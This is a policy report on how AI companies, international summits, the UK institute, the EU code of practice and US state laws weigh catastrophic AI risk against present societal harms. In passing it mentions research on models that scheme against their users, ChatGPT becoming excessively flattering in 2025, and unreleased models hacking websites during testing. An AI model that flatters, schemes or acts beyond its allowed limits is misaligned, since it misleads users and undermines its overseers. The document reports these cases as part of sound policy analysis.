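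Anthropic also lists Alignment and Interpretability teams, which did not join the institute. The company therefore mainly separates people who study AI's effects on the world from people who try to understand and change the models, rather than separating work on present harms from work on catastrophes. Economists in the institute may benefit from working next to people who know what the next model can do. One of the first hires, Zoë Hitzig, was hired to connect the economic research to how Anthropic trains its models. But if testing for cyberattacks becomes urgent, Clark could also move staff to it from the other two teams. Anthropic said it was expanding all three teams but didn't say how many people each had.

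In its answers to a survey in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI named two main groups, Safety Systems and Alignment. Most of the smaller teams and projects it listed concern advanced systems, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and research on models that scheme against their users. However, OpenAI also said that its standard pre-launch checks now cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using long conversations between simulated users and the model. The release process did not cover emotional reliance when ChatGPT became excessively flattering in 2025. In this case, OpenAI added a present harm to its safety work without dropping its work on catastrophic harms.

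OpenAI's support for outside research on AI and mental health is modest. It offered $2 million in grants and received more than 1,000 applications, so funding them all would have left less than $2,000 for each.

OpenAI also dissolved a safety team in 2024, the Superalignment group, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Both of the group's leaders had left, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had lost out to new products. If he was right, the work on catastrophic risk lost its resources to the company's commercial side, not to research on bias or jobs.

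Google DeepMind does both kinds of work too. Weidinger and colleagues developed their three levels of testing there, and the company's framework for severe risks now covers manipulation of users as well as misalignment. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside the company could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell how the company weighs one kind of harm against the other.

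Reliable staff numbers are rare. The survey asked each company how many technical employees its safety teams had. The Chinese company Z.ai reported at least ten, working on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers.

One of the index's expert reviewers in effect made a distraction argument about testing, saying that companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and that their focus was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blame on chatbots, and a test for biological weapons would not have caught the conversations in those cases. But running fewer weapons tests would not necessarily have led to more tests for self-harm, especially at companies that can afford both.

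### Grades for nine companies

Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They graded current harms and existential safety in separate categories, so readers can compare how companies handle the two concerns.

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
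| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The same three companies lead both columns. If the two sets of grades were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 1 in 84, since there are 84 ways to choose three companies out of nine. No company does comparatively well on existential safety while neglecting current harms, which one might expect to see if work on the first crowded out work on the second. There is no pattern among the other six companies, which all failed on existential safety whether they got a C− or an F for current harms.

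With only nine companies, this is no more than suggestive. The leaders are also large companies with plenty of money, so they can do more about both problems even if each dollar spent on one is a dollar less for the other. The reviewers may also have been more generous in both categories to companies they generally trusted.

The two columns also measure different things. The grade for existential safety depends on strategy, monitoring, research and help for outside researchers, while the grade for current harms depends heavily on models' scores on standard tests. It also covers privacy, watermarks, military use and a company's record of serious incidents. People had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors, which lowered the company's grade.

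The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this category probably understates the harm, because it leaves out most of AI's effects on education, the environment and the concentration of power. A company could get a good grade on current harms while its products put thousands of people out of work.

Changes in each company's grades over time would be better evidence than differences between companies. If a company's grade for one concern tended to fall when its grade for the other rose, that would suggest competition inside the company. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had also done very badly on existential safety in the previous edition of the index. The institute publishes the index about twice a year, but in 2026 it added serious incidents and military use to what it counts as current harms, so a company's grade can change even if its behaviour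 doesn't.

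## What happened when the world's AI summits moved from safety to impact?

When the world's AI summits moved from safety to impact, governments dropped catastrophic risk from their joint declaration. By then they had also dropped bias, privacy and human rights, so the attention AI safety lost didn't go to work on present harms. The declaration was mostly about economic growth and access to the technology. Catastrophic risk returned to governments' agendas in autumn 2026, mainly because the heads of AI companies raised it.

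There have been four summits so far. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counted how often each declaration refers to AI safety:

| Summit | Endorsed by | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
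| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

Published totals for Seoul and New Delhi vary slightly, so the table uses totals counted from the lists of names. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Bletchley Park and its critics

The British government invited about 150 people to the first summit and deliberately limited the topic to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, officials argued that existing forums such as the G7 mostly dealt with other parts of AI policy or included only rich countries.

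*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments' joint statement, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, either deliberate or unintentional. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and systems that people might fail to control. They didn't mention extinction, and CSIS reports that delegates thought existing systems were fairly easy to control.

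In the same declaration, governments named human rights, fairness, bias and privacy as issues they urgently needed to address. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the UK government's account as host, records disagreement about which risks should come first. It also says participants thought work on frontier risks was "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms.

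The governments' commitments were much more one-sided. They backed a scientific report on frontier AI, and a smaller group agreed with leading companies that governments would test new models before release. On bias and human rights, governments mostly welcomed the work of other bodies, such as the Council of Europe's work on a treaty.

Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made the best-known criticism in a speech at the US embassy in London. She described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Most of the civil society groups in the city that week met at the British Library because the British government hadn't invited them to Bletchley.

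Marsh, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that tracks harmful automated decisions, argued in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that governments give people power by giving them attention, and that Britain had given more power to people who already had plenty. He wrote that technology companies had spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main funds for European civil society groups working on AI spent about €2 million a year on advocacy. He wanted the new safety institutes to audit how companies treat their workers and the environment as well as how dangerous their models are.

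The critics had a good case about the agreed actions, though a weaker one about the declaration. It is less clear that the summit took attention away from present harms. If Britain hadn't held a summit on frontier models, it might have held no AI summit at all, and faulty insurance algorithms would have got no more attention than before.

### Safety fades in Seoul and Paris

At the Seoul summit, governments called for a network of national safety institutes, and sixteen AI companies signed voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. But the hosts had already widened the theme to "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, sees the summit as the start of a gradual shift in focus towards how countries use AI across their economies.

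The larger break came in Paris, where the French government replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the event had more than 1,000 participants and that France announced over €109 billion of investment there. Governments did take up some social questions. They wanted to narrow the digital divide and make AI sustainable, and they agreed to set up a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

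The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said it was too vague about global governance and didn't deal with harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech that hasty laws could kill AI.

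People worried about catastrophe were unhappy too. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Loss of control was still discussed at some of the roughly 100 side events but not on the main stage, so catastrophic risk had already lost prominence a year before the first summit with "impact" in its name.

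### The New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit was the first in the series in a developing country, and by far the largest. Its organisers counted about 600,000 visitors. The declaration, which India’s Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, has seven themes:

- human capital, meaning skills and retraining;
- access to AI for social empowerment;
- secure and trusted AI;
- resilience, innovation and efficiency, mainly in energy use;
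- AI in science;
- democratising AI resources, such as computing power;
- economic growth and social good.

The declaration contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety", although the working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI". Under "Secure and Trusted AI", governments agreed that it was important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects", and endorsed voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policies. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

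Here is how the two declarations compare:

| Topic | Bletchley Park | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | yes | no |
| Losing control of AI | yes | no |
| Human rights | yes | no |
| Fairness and bias | yes | no |
| Privacy | yes | no |
| Disinformation | yes | no |
| Access for poorer countries | briefly | at length |
| Skills and retraining | no | yes |
| AI's own energy use | no | yes |

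In New Delhi, governments wrote almost entirely about AI's benefits to society. They came closest to naming a harm when they acknowledged that AI needs more and more energy and natural resources. They presented even retraining as a way to realise AI's promise, and didn't mention the people whose jobs AI might take.

Counting words can mislead. The declaration does support a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The plan was for it to include tools for testing models and reducing bias, according to *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. The commons could help both fields, but no government or company has to use it.

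### What the companies promised

Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of two voluntary pledges.

Under the first, companies will publish anonymous, aggregated information on how people use their systems. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that this is meant to give policymakers evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Abhishek Singh, one of the summit's lead organisers, told Transformer that governments could use such data to plan retraining. He had in mind the kind of figures Anthropic already publishes.

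Suppose a government learns from the data that people in its country increasingly use chatbots to write advertising copy. It would know to watch copywriters, but not whether they were earning more because they worked faster or had lost their clients, since a copywriter without clients may not show up in any chatbot's records. To find out, officials would have to combine the companies' data with tax records or surveys of workers.

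Under the second commitment, companies will test their systems better in languages and cultures that they have neglected. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment a testament to years of research and advocacy. It is a gain for work on societal impact, and it could also help AI safety, because a model that refuses a request in English for help with a weapon might not refuse the same request in a language its makers hardly tested.

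In Seoul, companies had made promises about the dangers of their most advanced models, while in New Delhi they promised to report on how people use AI and to make it work for more people. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the two New Delhi promises as "a pair of safety commitments", which fits only a very broad meaning of safety. They don't cancel the Seoul promises, so a company can keep both.

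### Why India changed the subject

Abhishek Singh told Transformer that the emphasis had changed because the conversation had moved on since Bletchley and because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". He accepted that risks remained and said that the safety of frontier models was still under discussion.

Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk of one is low, because most people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI expect it to come from systems more capable than those of 2023.

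India had better reasons for focusing on impact. Singh and colleagues explain that many developing countries face overstretched hospitals, poor access to schools and unreliable harvests, and want to know which uses of AI help. The summit therefore launched the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of projects with measured results. One entry covers Adalat AI, which Indian courtrooms use and African countries with a similar legal tradition are now trying out. For governments with little money, a record of what worked elsewhere may be more useful than further discussion of superintelligence.

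India also wanted more countries to have a say. Only the United States and China can build frontier models, according to Transformer, and most other countries have to take what American and Chinese developers offer. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream discussion of AI safety had left out the expertise and realities of poorer countries. Her complaint was about who takes part rather than about the subject, since she and her partners planned to use the summit to launch a research network on AI safety.

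Frontier models can also endanger countries that don't build them. If a terrorist used an American model to design a virus, the disease would also reach India and Nigeria, where hospitals might cope less well. Because these countries would have had little power to prevent the catastrophe, they would be justified in demanding a say in frontier safety as well as better access to the models, though few governments seem to have asked for both.

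### What pushed catastrophic risk out?

One explanation is that the impact agenda weakened the summits' work on safety. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the dialogue group AI Safety Connect, worried before the summit that a broader agenda would dilute what governments had started at Bletchley. He said a good consultant would tell the hosts to pick one or two of their seven themes. Yudkowsky and Aguirre had the same worry about a broad definition of AI safety.

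Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Brookings Institution), argue instead that societal impact was never central to the summits and has now been "fully sidelined" too. In their view, governments moved away from governance and safety towards innovation and promoting national AI champions.

They base this partly on who was included in the summit's discussions. Heads of big technology companies attended the main discussions on the fourth day, but civil society organisations were left out. Alondra Nelson, who had defended a broad meaning of AI safety two years earlier, spoke on the only all-women panel, which the organisers put in a distant room as the last session of the last day. The summit also coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

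If societal impact had replaced catastrophic risk, we would expect governments to have said more about bias, rights and privacy in New Delhi than at Bletchley, but they said less. Both catastrophic risks and societal harms disappeared from the text, while growth and access took up more of it, which is roughly what Alanoca and Okolo describe.

The data centres that companies announced around the summit are an example. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises pledged $100 billion by 2035. Singh and colleagues report that most of India's data centres are in its most water-stressed cities, and cite an estimate that their water use will rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. Developers can build a data centre without a full environmental impact assessment. Someone who cared mainly about AI's effects on people would presumably want binding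 limits on water use, but governments at the New Delhi summit offered voluntary principles on efficiency.

Still, Alanoca and Okolo overstate the case a little. Better testing in neglected languages, data on jobs and cheaper access to computing are societal issues that researchers have wanted governments to take seriously. A farmer who gets good advice in her own language benefits, even if a company also gains a customer. The summit addressed some of AI's effects on society, and mainly neglected the harms and the people who study them.

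The hosts' wish for many endorsements probably also weakened the text. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration while continuing to "totally reject global governance of AI", and suggests that the declaration's voluntary language made this possible. China and Russia endorsed it too. Some of these countries might have refused if the declaration had included a sentence on human rights or compulsory testing, but outsiders can't tell who objected to what without the negotiating drafts.

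American politics, competition for investment and the size of the summits all changed between 2023 and 2026. Any of these changes could have weakened the summits' language on safety, even without the shift in focus to impact. The summits are therefore poor evidence that concern for societal harms crowds out concern for catastrophes.

### Britain's institute drops bias

Britain's AI Safety Institute moved in nearly the opposite direction. When it launched in 2023, the government said it would explore all the risks, from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

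Kyle insisted the institute's work wouldn't change. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he said the new name better reflected what the team had always focused on. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the institute mostly gave up work it had promised to do, rather than work it was already doing.

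Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the UK's AI institute had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected instead to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. AI Now argued that using frontier models for defence would itself threaten national security, because the models are easy to attack.

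In a letter to the chair of Parliament's technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This is the division of labour that Albergotti recommended. Kyle didn't say how much money or how many staff the other programmes had, so his letter doesn't show whether work on bias lost resources.

The institute still works on some harms that are already happening. It set up a team on criminal misuse, which covers fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also wrote that the government couldn't ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to the people who misuse them. He kept the institute's work on loss of control and on harms that a police force or an intelligence agency would recognise, but moved discrimination, which often involves no crime, elsewhere.

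In June 2025, the United States renamed its safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave priority to national security. Singh and colleagues describe a shift across these institutes from earlier concerns about bias and free speech to tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. So government institutes kept testing for some of the most serious dangers while the summits were moving away from AI safety.

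### The International AI Safety Report narrows too

The scientific report that governments backed at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Despite its title, it covered a great deal of societal impact, with sections on bias, privacy, copyright, jobs, the environment and market concentration in a few companies.

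The 2026 edition, published two weeks before the New Delhi summit, concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose systems. Its systemic risks are the labour market and human autonomy. The latter includes whether reliance on AI weakens people's critical thinking and what happens to those who turn to chatbots for company. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and manipulation come under malicious use. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own sections.

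The report covers jobs and autonomy, the two societal effects closest to gradual disempowerment. Its scope still overlaps with research on societal impact, but mostly where the effects come from AI becoming more capable. It does not review the evidence on facial recognition that works badly on dark skin, a problem that comes from a system not being capable enough.

Narrowing the scope may have improved the report. A group of scientists can review ten subjects more carefully than twenty, and Brookings found the new edition notably concrete about how to test models and reduce risks. The report also gave governments in New Delhi an up-to-date account of the risks, so a lack of scientific information can't explain why they left those risks out of their declaration.

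### Catastrophic risk returns in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the development of frontier AI because safeguards were falling behind. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that other major developers backed him but policymakers had mixed reactions. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that putting the agreement into practice would be harder. Within days, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) described a split over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

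Governments could no longer treat AI safety as something they had dealt with in 2023. On 24 September, Aguirre wrote in *Statement* (2026) that world leaders at the United Nations had called for reining in the race to superintelligence. His Future of Life Institute campaigns for this, so he had reason to interpret the speeches that way. He also thought that calls for a slower pace and more coordination fell short of the practical solutions needed. Around the same time, Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going amid global calls* (2026) reported news from China that it and the United States had agreed to an AI dialogue.

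Renewed concern didn't make governments cooperate smoothly. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute tested them, "because they're American companies". By 11 October it had reversed its request that developers withhold unreleased models from the British, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The dispute showed how much the institute depends on access to American models. Britain had agreed on such testing with several governments and companies at Bletchley, but the agreement was voluntary, and one government's request put it in doubt for a few weeks. Some countries have since passed binding rules for developers, which depend less on goodwill.

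India's position had hardly changed since February. Its technology ministry saw no reason to pause research, because Indian developers weren't at the frontier. The government was supporting 20 home-grown models, many of them for Indian languages or particular uses such as health care. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said India's more immediate concern was adopting AI more widely and managing the consequences. But the ministry hadn't dismissed the danger, since it was also tightening the rules for reporting AI-related cybersecurity incidents.

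The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit will have to deal with some governments that want frontier development to slow down and others that want more AI sooner. Lucia Velasco of Oxford University and colleagues have proposed splitting the work between two groups. A core group of leading AI countries and companies would discuss the safety of advanced models, and a broader group would discuss how AI can serve the public.

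That would let each group concentrate on its own subject, but most countries would be left out of decisions about models that could harm them. Tejas Bharadwaj, one of the Carnegie India scholars, suggests that Switzerland start talks on an international institution, loosely like the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models for the whole world. Countries too poor to test frontier models themselves could then learn how dangerous those models are and whether they work in local languages and conditions.

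## Which harms must developers of the most advanced models assess by law?

In the European Union, companies that develop the most advanced AI models must assess "systemic risks". If they follow the EU's code of practice, they must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider discrimination, privacy and other social harms, but can leave these out of the full assessment if they conclude that the risk isn't systemic. California's law covers only catastrophes. Colorado passed a law that would have made companies guard against discrimination by AI, but repealed that duty before it took effect.

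### What the EU counts as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places extra duties on developers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. A model normally falls into this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which would take about 12 days on 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because a great many people use it.

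The Act's definition of systemic risk, which Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has three conditions:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".
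- It can spread widely from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights include privacy and freedom from discrimination, so the definition covers the main concerns of AI ethics as well as AI safety. But many current harms may not meet the first condition, because old and simple systems cause them too.

The Act left the details of the assessment to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to draft it, including Yoshua Bengio, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. Companies don't have to sign the code, but CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must prove compliance another way.

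### How discrimination became optional

In the third draft, from March 2025, Oliver and colleagues made companies assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, where a model leads people into decisions that cause harm on a large scale.

The drafters put most other harms on a second list, for "potential consideration", which included discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment and democratic processes. The previous draft had made it compulsory to assess discrimination, as Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) point out in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*.

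For each of the four compulsory risks, a company had to define levels of danger in advance, including one it would consider unacceptable. A company that chose to assess discrimination didn't have to define these levels for it.

Oliver and colleagues said they had limited the compulsory list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Biological weapons fit this description, because only a very capable model could give an expert much help with one. Discrimination fits less well, since even a crude program for sorting job applications can discriminate. Oliver and colleagues stressed that many of the risks they had removed were serious, but thought other laws dealt with them better.

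The people who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament and the member states objected in a public letter. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, they argued that a model can pose a systemic risk simply because large numbers of people use it. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the article, had helped write the Act as a parliamentary staffer.

On the wording alone, the drafters seem to have the better case. The definition's second condition includes "reach" as one way for a risk to have a significant impact, but a risk that meets this condition must still meet the first. The critics have a stronger case on what lawmakers intended. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, notes that the Act's preamble gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risk. It would be odd for lawmakers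 to list these examples if they had meant to exclude them.

The drafters' reading can also produce a strange result. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues discuss R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's account, R1 was trained with too little computing power to count automatically as a systemic risk, but the EU could still designate it as one because it has many users. If DeepSeek then signed the code as drafted in March, it wouldn't have to address R1's biases, even though the EU had regulated the model because so many people use it.

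CDT also raises an objection that applies even if the drafters were right about the definition. It cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If this kind of prejudice grows with a model's capabilities, it may be specific to the most capable models after all.

Some also objected to including catastrophic risks on the list. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, argued in its comments on the draft, *EU AI Act*, that loss of control was "closer to a science-fiction scenario than to a hazard". It said that developers had no scientific consensus to follow on the subject, and that this would be hardest on small and open developers. The comparison to science fiction has become less convincing, because by autumn 2026 unreleased models had hacked websites during testing,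 though nobody had permanently lost control of one.

### Did catastrophic risk take discrimination's place?

The compulsory list had no fixed length, so including loss of control didn't require leaving out other harms. The previous draft had included both kinds of harm. In *Civil society's urgent warning*, the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others asked the Commission to add rights and children's safety to the list, but didn't ask it to remove loss of control. One signatory, The Future Society, also works on risks from advanced AI.

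Companies would accept only a limited amount of work. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a workshop where a participant said that the EU had to demand less of companies or it would miss out on AI innovation. They saw the draft as a sign that the process was giving way to corporate pressure. If they were right, companies would probably have opposed a rule on discrimination even if nobody had proposed one on loss of control.

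Catastrophic risk may still have had an indirect advantage. The civil society groups wrote that supporters of the draft had defended it as easy to comply with, because many companies already had similar safety frameworks. But the groups found that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited tried to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material. Companies had spent years developing tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, partly at the urging of safety researchers, and assessments of these risks were the easiest to make compulsory. One concern could plausibly have crowded out another this way without anyone intending it, though the drafters' legal argument would have led to much the same list.

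### The final text of July 2025

The European Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must still always assess the same four risks, but they can't ignore the others as easily as before.

Developers must first list the risks their model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples they must draw on, including discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to privacy, public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic. They must fully analyze any risk they identify as systemic, and may release the model only if they judge that risk acceptable.

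| | March 2025 draft | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The four named risks | Always assessed | Always assessed |
| Discrimination, privacy and similar risks | For "potential consideration" | Companies must consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |
| Measurable levels of danger | Compulsory only for the four | Compulsory for the four; for others, companies may use different criteria if levels aren't suitable |

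Suppose a company finds that its new model gives lower marks to job applicants who write in a particular dialect. The company must consider this bias because the appendix lists discrimination as an example. It must then ask whether the risk has three essential characteristics, which match the three conditions in the Act. The bias could easily affect many people if hundreds of employers use the model. But if the company's older and weaker models had the same bias, it could decide that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and assess it no further. That decision would be much harder to justify if the bias had grown as the company's models became more capable, as in the research CDT cites.

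The drafters gave the critics part of what they wanted. A company can no longer simply ignore discrimination, but it makes the first judgement about its own model and has a commercial reason to identify few systemic risks.

One of the four harms, harmful manipulation, is hard to classify as only an AI safety topic, because researchers on societal impact have studied the problems it covers for years. The final definition includes attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations, which could damage democracy and harm people whom a model targets because of characteristics such as race or religion.

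### How companies have applied the code

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral voiced support for the code in July 2025, while Meta said it wouldn't sign. The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the duties only from August 2026, by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

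Outsiders can't easily tell how companies treat the risks they aren't always required to assess. Companies send full reports to the AI Office, but CSET found that they have to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The public might never learn that a company had dismissed a risk such as discrimination after barely considering it.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, illustrates how a company could apply the code. It is a template for an imaginary developer, so it isn't evidence of what any real company does. The developer always selects the four named risks. To decide whether to add others, it considers whether they stem from its models' advanced capabilities and could have a large impact on society.

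In METR's example, a model reaches a certain level of danger for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would have to check its customers' identities before releasing such a model's dangerous abilities. METR reminds developers to set levels for every risk they select, not just the four. But in the August 2025 version, its examples of other risks to review included concentration of power and economic security, but not discrimination or privacy.

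The imaginary developer does promise to explain publicly why it included or excluded each risk. If real companies did the same, bias researchers could check those explanations against their own evidence.

Companies sometimes assess harms beyond the four. OpenAI, for example, tests for emotional reliance, though lawsuits may have prompted those tests more than the code did.

### California's law on catastrophes

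American states have tended to deal with one concern at a time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers of frontier models must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Newsom signed the act in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill on catastrophic risk.

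SB 53 has a numerical threshold. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
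- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude many harms. The law would cover 60 deaths from a virus that a model helped a terrorist release, but not 60 suicides over a year by people who had talked to the same chatbot. Nor would it cover a biased hiring model that cost each of a million applicants $2,000 in lost wages, because the $2 billion total would be neither property damage nor the result of one incident. Gradual disempowerment also falls outside the law because it has no single triggering event.

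With a narrow definition, companies know roughly what they have to look for, and officials can tell whether they looked. In the EU, a company and a regulator could argue for months over whether a harm is "specific" to advanced capabilities. California's lawmakers avoided that argument by leaving most social harms to other laws.

In November 2025, METR revised its template so that companies could use one framework for both SB 53 and the EU code. A company that follows the EU code should already have done most of the risk assessment it needs for California, though the reverse isn't true.

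### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 instead addressed discrimination. It would have required both developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent it. The act also included yearly impact assessments, programmes to manage risk, and a duty to tell the state's attorney general about discrimination, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

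None of this took effect. Legislators delayed the law, and then Elon Musk sued over it. According to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), the Justice Department also intervened and a federal court issued an injunction. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which will apply from 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law has no general duty to prevent discrimination. Legislators also dropped the risk management programmes, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center criticised in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

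Colorado's new law covers automated technology that companies use to make "consequential decisions". People affected by these decisions will have rights similar to those Americans have had over credit reports since 1970, including the right to an explanation of how AI contributed. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that companies can't use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to one another. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

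Explanations after a decision are a poor substitute for testing before it. For example, a bank's software might reject 100 people for loans, 60 of them from a minority that makes up 30% of otherwise similar applicants. Each might receive an accurate explanation, such as a short credit history, but none would see the pattern without comparing their results with everyone else's. The old law would have required the bank to look for such patterns itself.

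ArentFox Schiff attributes the change to criticism that the old duties would stifle innovation. People worried about extinction don't seem to have played any part in it. California's law on catastrophes survived while Colorado's law on discrimination did not, but the two states have different politics and the laws required different things. SB 53 mostly requires a few very large companies to publish information, whereas Colorado's original law would have affected ordinary employers and banks, which gave it many more opponents.

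### Attempts to override the states

Congress might replace some of these laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

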